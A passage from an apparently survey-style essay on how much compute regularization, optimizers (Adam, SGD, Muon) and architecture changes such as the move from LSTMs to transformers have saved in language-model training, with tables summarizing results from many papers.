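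Other researchers had proposed using dropout only early in training, to stabilize it. Liu and colleagues tried this for the first 35% of training, and it also gave worse results than no dropout. They show the losses in graphs without exact values, so it is hard to convert the harm into an amount of compute. They also trained the larger Pythia model on only four texts at a time, far fewer than usual. But their result agrees with what Gundlach and colleagues found when they switched off dropout in LSTMs. Liu and colleagues kept dropout when they adapted BERT to specific tasks, because that involved two or three passes over a small dataset.

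Repeated data can also make a regularizer look like a way to save time. *No Train No Gain* (2023) found that layer dropping, which skips random layers during training, prevents overfitting over many passes through the data. This may explain much of its apparent efficiency gain when training BERT, since its inventors trained for 186 passes, compared with 40 for the original BERT.

### Rules that fail at larger scale

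In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) argues that the move to single-pass training undermined much more than dropout. A model's loss on new data is its training loss plus the gap between the two. On a small dataset, a large network can bring its training loss close to zero, so researchers reduce its loss on new data mainly by narrowing the gap. When there is more text than the model can absorb, the gap is negligible, and researchers reduce the loss on new data by lowering the training loss, mostly through scale.

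One of Xiao's examples is L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on new ImageNet photographs from 70.3% to 76.4%, while lowering its accuracy on the training images. In a language model with 151 million weights, it lowered the loss only from 2.980 to 2.975. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, lowered the loss to 2.952. The language model's training and test losses were almost the same in all of these runs, so weight decay must have helped in some way other than by reducing overfitting.

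Xiao also tested the rule that small batches give better results. It held on ImageNet, but language models did best with medium-sized batches, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each batch size. Another rule is that the best learning rate is close to the highest stable one. This held for a small ResNet, but the language models did best far below that limit. The rule was already doubtful for images, though, because De and Smith had found residual networks that also did best at much lower rates.

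Some methods matched or beat the alternative at small scale but did worse at larger scale. Keeping the learning rate fixed worked about as well as lowering it in proportion to the model's width, up to a width of 1,024, but fell further behind as width increased beyond that. In another test, Xiao combined gated feed-forward layers, stronger weight decay and rescaled gradients. This combination beat the baseline in small runs but lost to it above roughly 2 to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Xiao could not explain why. Curves fitted to runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP predicted the reversal at 4 to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than ten times the compute at which it occurred.

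These reversals have little to do with overfitting. They make small experiments an unreliable guide to which techniques are necessary, as do the changes in ranking that Tay and colleagues found between architectures.

### Regularization returns when text runs short

Xiao's argument assumes that new text is plentiful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. To study a future shortage of text, they trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute.

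With the usual weight decay of 0.1, loss began to rise after too many passes over the data, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The estimated best loss for this recipe was 3.75. For the two largest models, the best weight decay was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value. At their peak learning rate, a weight that the gradient doesn't reinforce would shrink to about 4% of its size in 1,000 steps, compared with about 90% at the usual setting, so only patterns that keep recurring in the data can maintain large weights.

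With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models were always better, and loss approached an estimated limit of 3.43. The usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to match this limit, or 2.09 times as much to match the best model that Kim and colleagues trained. More compute would not help because the usual recipe's loss had stopped falling, so the compute-equivalent gain of strong weight decay has no finite value for target losses below 3.75. By this measure, regularization in this experiment was harder to replace than most of the famous architectural inventions.

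Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Doing this with five models of 1.4 billion weights each improved results as much as training on 3.75 times as much data would have, and the estimated limit for this approach was 5.17 times. Running many models takes a lot of computation, but a single model with 300 million weights kept 83% of the improvement from eight models of that size after training partly on text that the eight had generated.

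Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, worked out when strong weight decay becomes worthwhile. In its simplest form, their formula for the extra loss caused by repetition is

P·R·N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of weights, U the number of unique tokens and P a constant that depends on the training recipe. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered P by about 70%. But it also increased the loss in single-pass training at every compute budget, so it helps only when there is enough repetition. The table shows perplexities for models whose size and number of passes Lovelace and colleagues chose using a fuller version of the formula.

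| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, strong weight decay was a clear improvement with 250 million tokens and slightly harmful with 500 million.

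A little repetition does not require special treatment. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second pass over the same text is worth 87 to 102% as much as an equal amount of new text. The best number of passes over a fixed dataset fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers already have to repeat text more in specialized subjects. In one experiment with scarce mathematical text, from *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), accuracy peaked after about 50 passes and then fell sharply.

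Small batches, which had not helped Xiao's language models, are useful again when data repeats, and they can make very strong weight decay unnecessary. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a billion tokens. Reducing the batch from 512 texts to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977, probably because the noisier gradients made memorization harder. At the smaller batch size, a moderate weight decay of 0.3 was enough throughout. However, small batches make training slow. By Min's very rough extrapolation, a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years to get close to its best loss.

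Weak regularization can also distort comparisons between designs, much as uneven tuning did for LSTMs. Several researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words, beat ordinary transformers on repeated data. Xu, Wu and colleagues reproduced this result in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) using the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion model's figure is an upper limit on its true loss, so the two are roughly equal.

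Hiding words still helped a little. When Xu and colleagues also trained the ordinary model to predict text from partly hidden input, its loss fell by up to 0.03, which they estimate is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much data. Hiding words is similar to applying dropout to the input. Dropout is also back in use. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists it among the proposed remedies for repeated text.

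All these experiments used far less text than commercial models do, so the exact gains may not carry over. But Kim and colleagues note that their methods closely resemble those used when deep learning was short of data. Researchers who recreated that shortage did not need to bring back layer-by-layer pretraining, because they can now train deep networks all at once. It comes closest to a technique that nobody ever needed, although in 2006 the alternative might have been months of computing. Dropout and strong weight decay are unnecessary only as long as there is enough new text.

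## Adam and other optimizers

Regularization methods have changed over time, but nearly all large language models have been trained with Adam, an optimizer from 2014. Researchers once reported that transformers were untrainable with the simpler method Adam replaced. Experiments in 2025 showed that the simpler method can match Adam, but only in conditions that would make a large training run take years. Newer optimizers, such as Muon, need less data than Adam to reach the same loss, but researchers disagree about whether that advantage shrinks as models grow.

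### Two update rules

The simpler method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer calculates the gradient g on a random batch of examples and moves every weight w against it:

w ← w − η·g

Here η is the learning rate. Most versions add momentum, which replaces g with a running average of recent gradients so that some of the noise cancels.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

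m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε)

Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.95 for β₂, and ε again prevents division by zero. Since √v is the recent size of that weight's gradient, the step depends on how consistent the gradient is and hardly at all on its size. AdamW, the usual version for language models, adds weight decay.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both starting at 1, and its loss is 50a² + 0.5b². The gradient is 100a for the first weight and b for the second. SGD needs a learning rate below 0.02, because at higher rates the first weight overshoots zero by more at every step. At 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to 0.01. Adam divides out the factor of 100, so at the same learning rate both weights follow the same path and get close to zero in somewhat more than 100 steps.

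Adam can do this only for one weight at a time. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a unit. It replaces the matrix of averaged gradients with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which gives every direction of change the same strength. Suppose the averaged gradient has rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). It combines a strong pattern that changes all four weights equally with a pattern 100 times weaker that moves the diagonal weights one way and the others the opposite way. Adam's first step would change all four weights equally and lose the weaker pattern. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contain both patterns in equal amounts. A chip can approximate this update with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Developers still use AdamW for the word tables, the output layer and other weights that don't suit Muon.

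### Training transformers with SGD

Until about 2018, image researchers generally preferred SGD with momentum to Adam because it gave better accuracy on new images, but transformers seemed to be an exception. To test when SGD works for them, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, using texts of 512 tokens, in *Is your batch size the problem?* They tuned the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam.

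| Texts per batch | Steps (approximate) | Adam, perplexity | SGD, perplexity | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 10,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

SGD looks useless with the largest batch, as in the older reports, but nearly matches Adam with the smallest. In longer runs with only about 16,000 tokens per batch, SGD overtook Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion weights.

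SGD's wins are less convincing than the near tie, because Adam also needs different settings for small batches. Srećković and colleagues left β₂ at 0.95, which probably held Adam back in their smallest batches. At that setting, the weight of past gradients in Adam's running average of squared gradients halves about every 14 steps, and 14 tiny batches contain little text. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) raised β₂ so that the average always covered the same number of tokens. On a model with 124 million weights, Adam with one text per batch then matched a tuned AdamW with 512 texts per batch, while SGD did slightly worse. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD without momentum matched a standard AdamW recipe, but Adam with one text per batch beat it.

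Xiao's finding that small batches are worse for language models had the same cause. When Marek and colleagues repeated that experiment and adjusted β₂, small batches were no longer worse.

### Why large batches favour Adam

Rare words alone can't explain Adam's advantage over SGD, although a popular explanation is that SGD learns them too slowly. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD fell furthest behind on rare words when batches were large but not when they were small, even though rare words were about equally common in both. When they combined the two optimizers, steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length worked about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length worked about as badly as SGD. So SGD's main problem with large batches is the direction of its steps.

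Their own explanation concerns noise, and it is easiest to see in a method that moves every weight a fixed distance according to the sign of its gradient, much as Adam does. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 1% as large as the random variation between examples. The average over a batch of 100 examples has the correct sign about 54% of the time, and the average over 400 has it about 58% of the time. Because wrong moves cancel right ones, the weight advances on average by 8% of a full step with the smaller batch and 16% with the larger. A larger batch therefore makes each step more effective, until the sign is nearly always correct.

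SGD's average step is the true gradient times the learning rate, whatever the batch size. SGD could therefore make up for taking fewer steps only by using a higher learning rate, and the steepest directions limit how high that rate can go, as weight a did in the example. In the experiments, Adam's best learning rate was five times as high for the largest batches as for the smallest, while SGD's was the same for both.

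### Equal operations, unequal time

SGD with small batches needs about as many operations as Adam, since both process the same number of tokens. But smaller batches mean more steps, and each step has to wait for the weights from the one before. A chip also has to load the weights from memory, and Marek and colleagues note that it has to process at least several hundred tokens at a time to spend longer calculating than moving data. For a large cluster, that can mean many millions of tokens per batch.

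According to *Dion* (2025), Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, which took about a million steps. Batches of 16,000 tokens, like those of the largest SGD run, would have required nearly a billion steps. Even at ten steps a second, that would take about three years, and adding chips would hardly help. Small batches are a much better trade-off on a single graphics card. The SGD run with a billion weights took five days, and plain SGD saves memory because it stores no running averages.

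Adam is therefore replaceable in terms of the number of operations needed, but SGD is a poor replacement for a developer who wants to use thousands of chips at once. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer changed the compute needed to train a small transformer by less than a factor of two, but this figure would probably differ at another batch size.

Still, if nobody had invented Adam, another way of adjusting step sizes could probably have served the same purpose. Rosie Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that rescaling the updates only in the normalization layers and the final layer closed most of the gap with Adam. Lion, an optimizer found by computer search, uses only the sign of an averaged gradient and does about as well as AdamW.

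### What equal tuning did to the claimed speedups

Many researchers have announced optimizers that train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten of these alternatives with AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They measured speedup as a compute-equivalent gain over AdamW, counted in training tokens.

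The older comparisons often used a poorly tuned AdamW. Many copied their settings from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only that recipe's learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Giving every optimizer the same settings was also unfair, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Comparing optimizers partway through training could also give the wrong ranking, because their loss curves sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell.

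After equal tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all multiply gradients by matrices. SOAP applies Adam's rule after rotating the gradient to line up with its main patterns. The matrix-based optimizers' speedup over AdamW shrank from as much as 1.4 times at 130 million weights to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks and AdamW 67.15%, so the small speedup did not visibly improve ability. A fitted scaling law predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

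At the 4.1-fold annual growth in compute budgets used earlier, a 1.4-fold gain equals about three months of compute growth, and a 1.1-fold gain equals less than one month. A developer who measured the gain on a small model and assumed it was constant would overestimate the gain on a large one.

### Whether Muon's advantage really shrinks

Shortly before that comparison, the company Moonshot AI had reported a much larger gain, estimating that Muon needs about 52% of the compute that AdamW does (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*). The company used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. It then trained the far larger Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which also lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon.

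These runs show that Muon works at large scale, but they are weaker evidence of how much it improves on AdamW. Moonshot AI also trained a version of Moonlight with AdamW, but only on about 1.2 trillion tokens, and the full-length runs have no AdamW counterpart. Muon can also make attention scores grow too large, so Kimi K2 used a version that shrinks the query and key weights when this happens. Another model, *Motif 3* (2026), adopted the same remedy, but in early tests it shrank some key weights towards zero faster than training could restore them.

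In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most direct challenge to the finding that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million weights, then used theory to adjust the learning rate for larger models. They also reduced weight decay in proportion to the model's width. With these adjustments, Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights. When they left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

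Qiu and colleagues point out that, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. Slightly wrong settings could therefore hide the whole gain in dispute. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their settings for 1.2 billion weights from smaller models. They checked the extrapolated settings for AdamW with a full search but report no such check for Muon, so Muon's settings may have been worse.

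Some of the same researchers later found another way to preserve the gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hyperball, a method that fixes the size of each weight matrix and each update. Normalization largely cancels the effect of a matrix's overall size, so an update's effect depends on how far it turns the matrix. The same update turns a matrix half as far if its weights are twice as large. Weight decay controls this only indirectly, by limiting how large the weights become.

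| Comparison with AdamW | Weights | Muon's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | about 2 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 130 million | up to 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 |

With Hyperball, the gain at 1.2 billion weights also grew with longer training. At 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. Some of this improvement may come from Hyperball rather than Muon, because Hyperball also cut the steps Adam needed on a public benchmark from 5,625 to 4,875.

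Poor settings therefore probably caused at least part of the shrinkage in the 2025 comparison. Larger experiments support this. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active for each token, on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW and still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. AdamW thus has a milder form of the problem that SGD has at much smaller batch sizes. Muon's advantage may shrink with model size at a fixed batch size, but it could still grow if developers keep enlarging their batches to use more chips.

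### Time and fine-tuning

Muon's extra calculations can cancel its savings in data. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models after equal training time. Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found something similar in image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights, where Muon was better per step but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

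Better software can remove most of this overhead. In NVIDIA's measurements on Kimi K2, each chip did 1,029 trillion operations a second on the model itself with Muon, about 2% fewer than the 1,051 trillion with AdamW.

An optimizer that lowers pretraining loss may also lose its advantage after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. In larger models, this reversal took fewer tokens per weight. So even if Muon's saving in pretraining stays at 1.4-fold, its benefit to the finished model could shrink with scale.

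## How much compute each invention was worth, 2012 to 2023

Most of the experiments described so far measured one invention at a time. Two groups have tried to estimate how much compute all the inventions in language modelling saved together, and their results are hard to reconcile. A trend fitted to hundreds of published models suggests that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 in nine years. In experiments on small models, the savings were less than 100-fold. The experimental estimate comes close to the larger figure only if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with scale.

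### A trend fitted to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers. For 231 of them they knew the publication date, the number of weights N, the number of training tokens D and the perplexity on the Penn Treebank or one of two WikiText datasets. They fitted these results with

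L = A/(N·e^(aT))^α + B/(D·e^(bT))^β

where T is the time in years since a reference date. The first term is the loss from having too few weights, and the second is the loss from having too little data. The exponentials stand for better methods. If b is 0.7, for example, a developer gets as much from one token as a developer a year earlier got from two.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. In the final conference paper, they report that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 22,000 over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, or 14.4 halvings. They estimate that the compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so growth in compute contributed more than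 better methods did.

The 22,000-fold total is an extrapolation, as Ho and colleagues stress. No comparison in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Their preferred formula also gives every method the same exponents, so it would count a gain that grows with scale as steady improvement over time. Versions in which the exponents change over the years fit almost as well, so we can't tell from the data which description is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, also had too few models at different compute budgets to analyze how gains depend on scale.

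### Three figures for the transformer

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a factor that multiplies every transformer's predicted loss. In the preprint, the transformer lowers loss by 4.6%, which they convert to a 7.2-fold compute gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). In the conference paper, it lowers loss by 5.4%, for a 9.6-fold gain (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). Both gains are for a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. The conference paper's conclusion still gives a range of 3 to 46, apparently left over from the preprint.

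Gundlach and colleagues cite a gain of about 60-fold, which probably comes from an older result by Hernandez and Brown that Ho and colleagues quote. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2014 recurrent translation system needed 61 times as much compute as a 2017 transformer to reach the same quality. The comparison includes three years of other improvements to translation systems, so it probably overstates the transformer's own contribution.

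Loss falls so slowly with compute in this fit that a 5.4% reduction in loss can be worth almost ten times the compute. The preprint's exponents imply a compute exponent of about 0.025, so ten times the compute lowers loss by only 5.6%. If the true exponent were 0.05, a 5.4% reduction would be worth only about three times the compute.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that selection bias may have distorted the exponents. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, but methods vary, and developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good theirs are. If developers with weak methods compensate by training on more data, data looks less useful than it is, and the formula overestimates yearly progress. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, it underestimates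 progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in one case where weaker methods went with more data, and as 16.5% in one where better methods did.

Experiments that hold the method fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. From this difference, Whitfill makes a first guess that the fitted rate of progress is about nine times too high. That correction seems too large, because dividing the rate by nine would reduce nine years of progress from 22,000-fold to about threefold, less than researchers have measured in experiments even with tiny models. Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data. But the criticism is a good reason to prefer experiments, in which researchers choose the method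 and the compute independently.

### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, which is poor, but it was the lowest that every version could reach.

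| Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each addition | Normalization of each branch's input | 1.87 |
| SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position signal | Rotary position signal | 1.44 |
| Ordinary feed-forward layers (GELU) | Gated feed-forward layers (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Layer normalization | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Inverse-square-root learning-rate schedule | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

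A sinusoidal signal adds a fixed wave pattern to each token's vector. A rotary signal turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so attention scores reflect the distance between tokens. The largest gain in the table, 1.87-fold, equals about five months of growth in compute budgets at 4.1-fold a year. Like the earlier normalization comparisons, these figures leave out any effect on the risk that a large training run fails.

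The gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates their combined effect. The current transformer differs from a 2017-style one in four ways: its normalization, position signal, feed-forward layers and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains from these changes multiply to 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four together, they measured a gain of only 1.33. With the step from LSTMs to transformers included, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. The gap is probably due to the bias of ablations mentioned earlier, which arises because designers fit the rest of a system around each component.

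The overlap may be smaller than it appears. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from smooth curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead, they found gains of 2.7 and 5.9. The separate gains in the table also seem to come from individual runs, so 2.7 is the fairer figure to compare with the predicted 3.55.

For inventions they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues use estimates from other papers. Mixture of experts, the design behind the Switch Transformer, adds a factor of about 2, better datasets about 3, and better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) about 1.6. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. That leaves a factor of 290 between the small-scale experiments and the figure of 22,000.

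### How the transformer's gain grows

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and both styles of transformer at a range of sizes. They fitted a scaling law to each family's best results at each level of compute.

| Design | Scaling exponent α | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Current transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

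The two transformers improve with compute at almost the same rate, so the gain from the changes made between them is nearly constant. The LSTM improves more slowly, so the 2017-style transformer's gain over it grows with the transformer's compute budget, raised to the power of about 0.33 (0.089/0.067 − 1). Each thousandfold increase in the budget multiplies the gain by about ten.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP, switching from an LSTM to a transformer is worth about 6 times the compute (7.9 divided by 1.33). The budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023 is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, 13 million times larger. Over that range the gain grows by a factor of about 220, to about 1,300. This is close to the 1,309 they report for all scale-dependent progress. They attribute that progress partly to the transformer and partly to a later change in how developers split compute between model size and data.

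### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

Because training compute is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model only by using less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any increase in compute on model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues take from that work, the powers are about 0.45 for N and 0.55 for D:

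L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

The table applies both rules to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Rule | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 2.12 |

By this formula, the best ratio is even higher than the usual 20 tokens per weight. A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule can reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute, which is the gain from rebalancing at this budget.

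Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute a 352-fold gain to replacing LSTMs with transformers trained by the Kaplan rule, and a further 3.7-fold gain to correcting the rule. This division understates the effect of architecture, because it compares LSTMs using the best split found for them with transformers using a poor one. If both designs use a good split, the full factor of about 1,300 belongs to the architecture.

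Developers also departed from the Kaplan rule at larger budgets. At the budget of PaLM, a 2022 Google model with 540 billion weights, the rule would have called for some 2.3 trillion. The same formula gives a gain of about 25 from abandoning the rule at that budget, but only about 3.6 from rebalancing the split Google actually chose. Ho and colleagues used a different calculation and found a gain of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and 4 at PaLM's.

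### Adding up the gains

Gains multiply, so shares of the total make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 10 counts as 1 and a factor of 100 counts as 2.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer under the Kaplan rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Improvements with constant gain | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
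| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, so the experiments and extrapolation together account for 81% of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the factor of 22,000 as progress from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. If compute needs had halved every eight months for all 11 years, the total would be about 93,000, and the unexplained factor would be about 28 rather than 6.5. The lower figure is right only if methods hardly improved between 2012 and 2014.

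Better data could explain some of the remainder. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that recent progress in pretraining comes mostly from data. Mixture of experts may also be worth more than the assumed factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites one paper that estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both papers, the gain grows with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would close more than half of the 6.5-fold gap, measured on a logarithmic scale.

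### Testing the extrapolation

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights and a single layer of 384 units. About 19.3 million of the weights were in its word table, which stored 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, and only about 1.2 million were in the recurrent layer. Most of the computation therefore went into scoring possible next tokens rather than updating the memory. The recurrent layer grows with the square of an LSTM's width, while the word table grows only in proportion to it, so the measured curve may not show how loss would fall once the recurrent layer dominated.

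The extrapolation also extends about eight powers of ten beyond the largest experiments, which used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 transformer trained with 1,309 times less compute.

Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, which changes the LSTM's exponent by only about 0.006. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the whole LSTM curve shift, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but such curves conflict with the losses they measured. Changing the assumed irreducible loss mattered much less. The statistical errors on the fitted exponents are no more than 0.001, so poor settings are a greater concern than noise.

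The range looks narrower when expressed as a delay. Without the constant improvements, 485 to 35,860 corresponds to about 3.7 to 6.8 years of growth in compute budgets at 4.1-fold a year. The central estimate of 1,309 is about five years.

Changes between versions of the paper show similar uncertainty. The first version (November 2025) accounted for a total gain of 6,930. The current version (November 2026) accounts for 3,360, even though the measured gain of the current transformer over the LSTM at small scale rose from 6.28 to 7.9.

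Some experimental conditions favoured the transformer. Training cut off the LSTM's gradients after 32 tokens, and the researchers tuned the learning rate much more thoroughly than other settings. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, which helped the LSTM because its greatest weakness is using text further back. The transformer's advantage could have been larger with longer texts.

At the budget of the larger 2017 transformer, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the formula implies a roughly 160-fold gain over the LSTM, but results with more elaborate recurrent networks suggest that removing recurrence accounts for only a small part of it. The recurrent translator RNMT+ slightly beat that transformer while doing about 10% fewer operations per sentence. ParaRNN's LSTM did the same for general text at a much larger budget. These results don't contradict the measurements on plain one-layer LSTMs, because both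 networks had many layers and borrowed techniques from the transformer, and RNMT+ also used attention.

This may also explain part of the difference from the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found a gain of only 8.4 for the transformer at 10²² FLOP. Their data on older designs came from papers in which the networks often had several layers and were tuned for the test datasets. Their formula also assumes that transformers and older networks have the same exponents, which keeps the gain almost constant. The transformer's true advantage over the best recurrent network that people could have built in 2017 is probably between the two estimates.

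*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the experiments as conclusive evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales. As an extreme illustration, it considers a model in which better methods eventually stop helping if compute stops growing. The experiments support some dependence on scale, but they don't measure its size precisely enough to be conclusive.

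### Whether architecture changes the exponent

Developers can make up for a worse architecture with a fixed multiple of compute only if the architecture doesn't change the scaling exponent. Earlier studies differ on how often that is true.

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues measured how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better models shifted the curve but did not seem to change its exponent. Bansal and colleagues also found little difference in the exponents when they compared ordinary transformers with other translation models, including a hybrid of transformer and LSTM, in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022). In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), by contrast, Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs scaled differently from transformers on speech, with the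 LSTM more efficient at small scale and the transformer at large scale.

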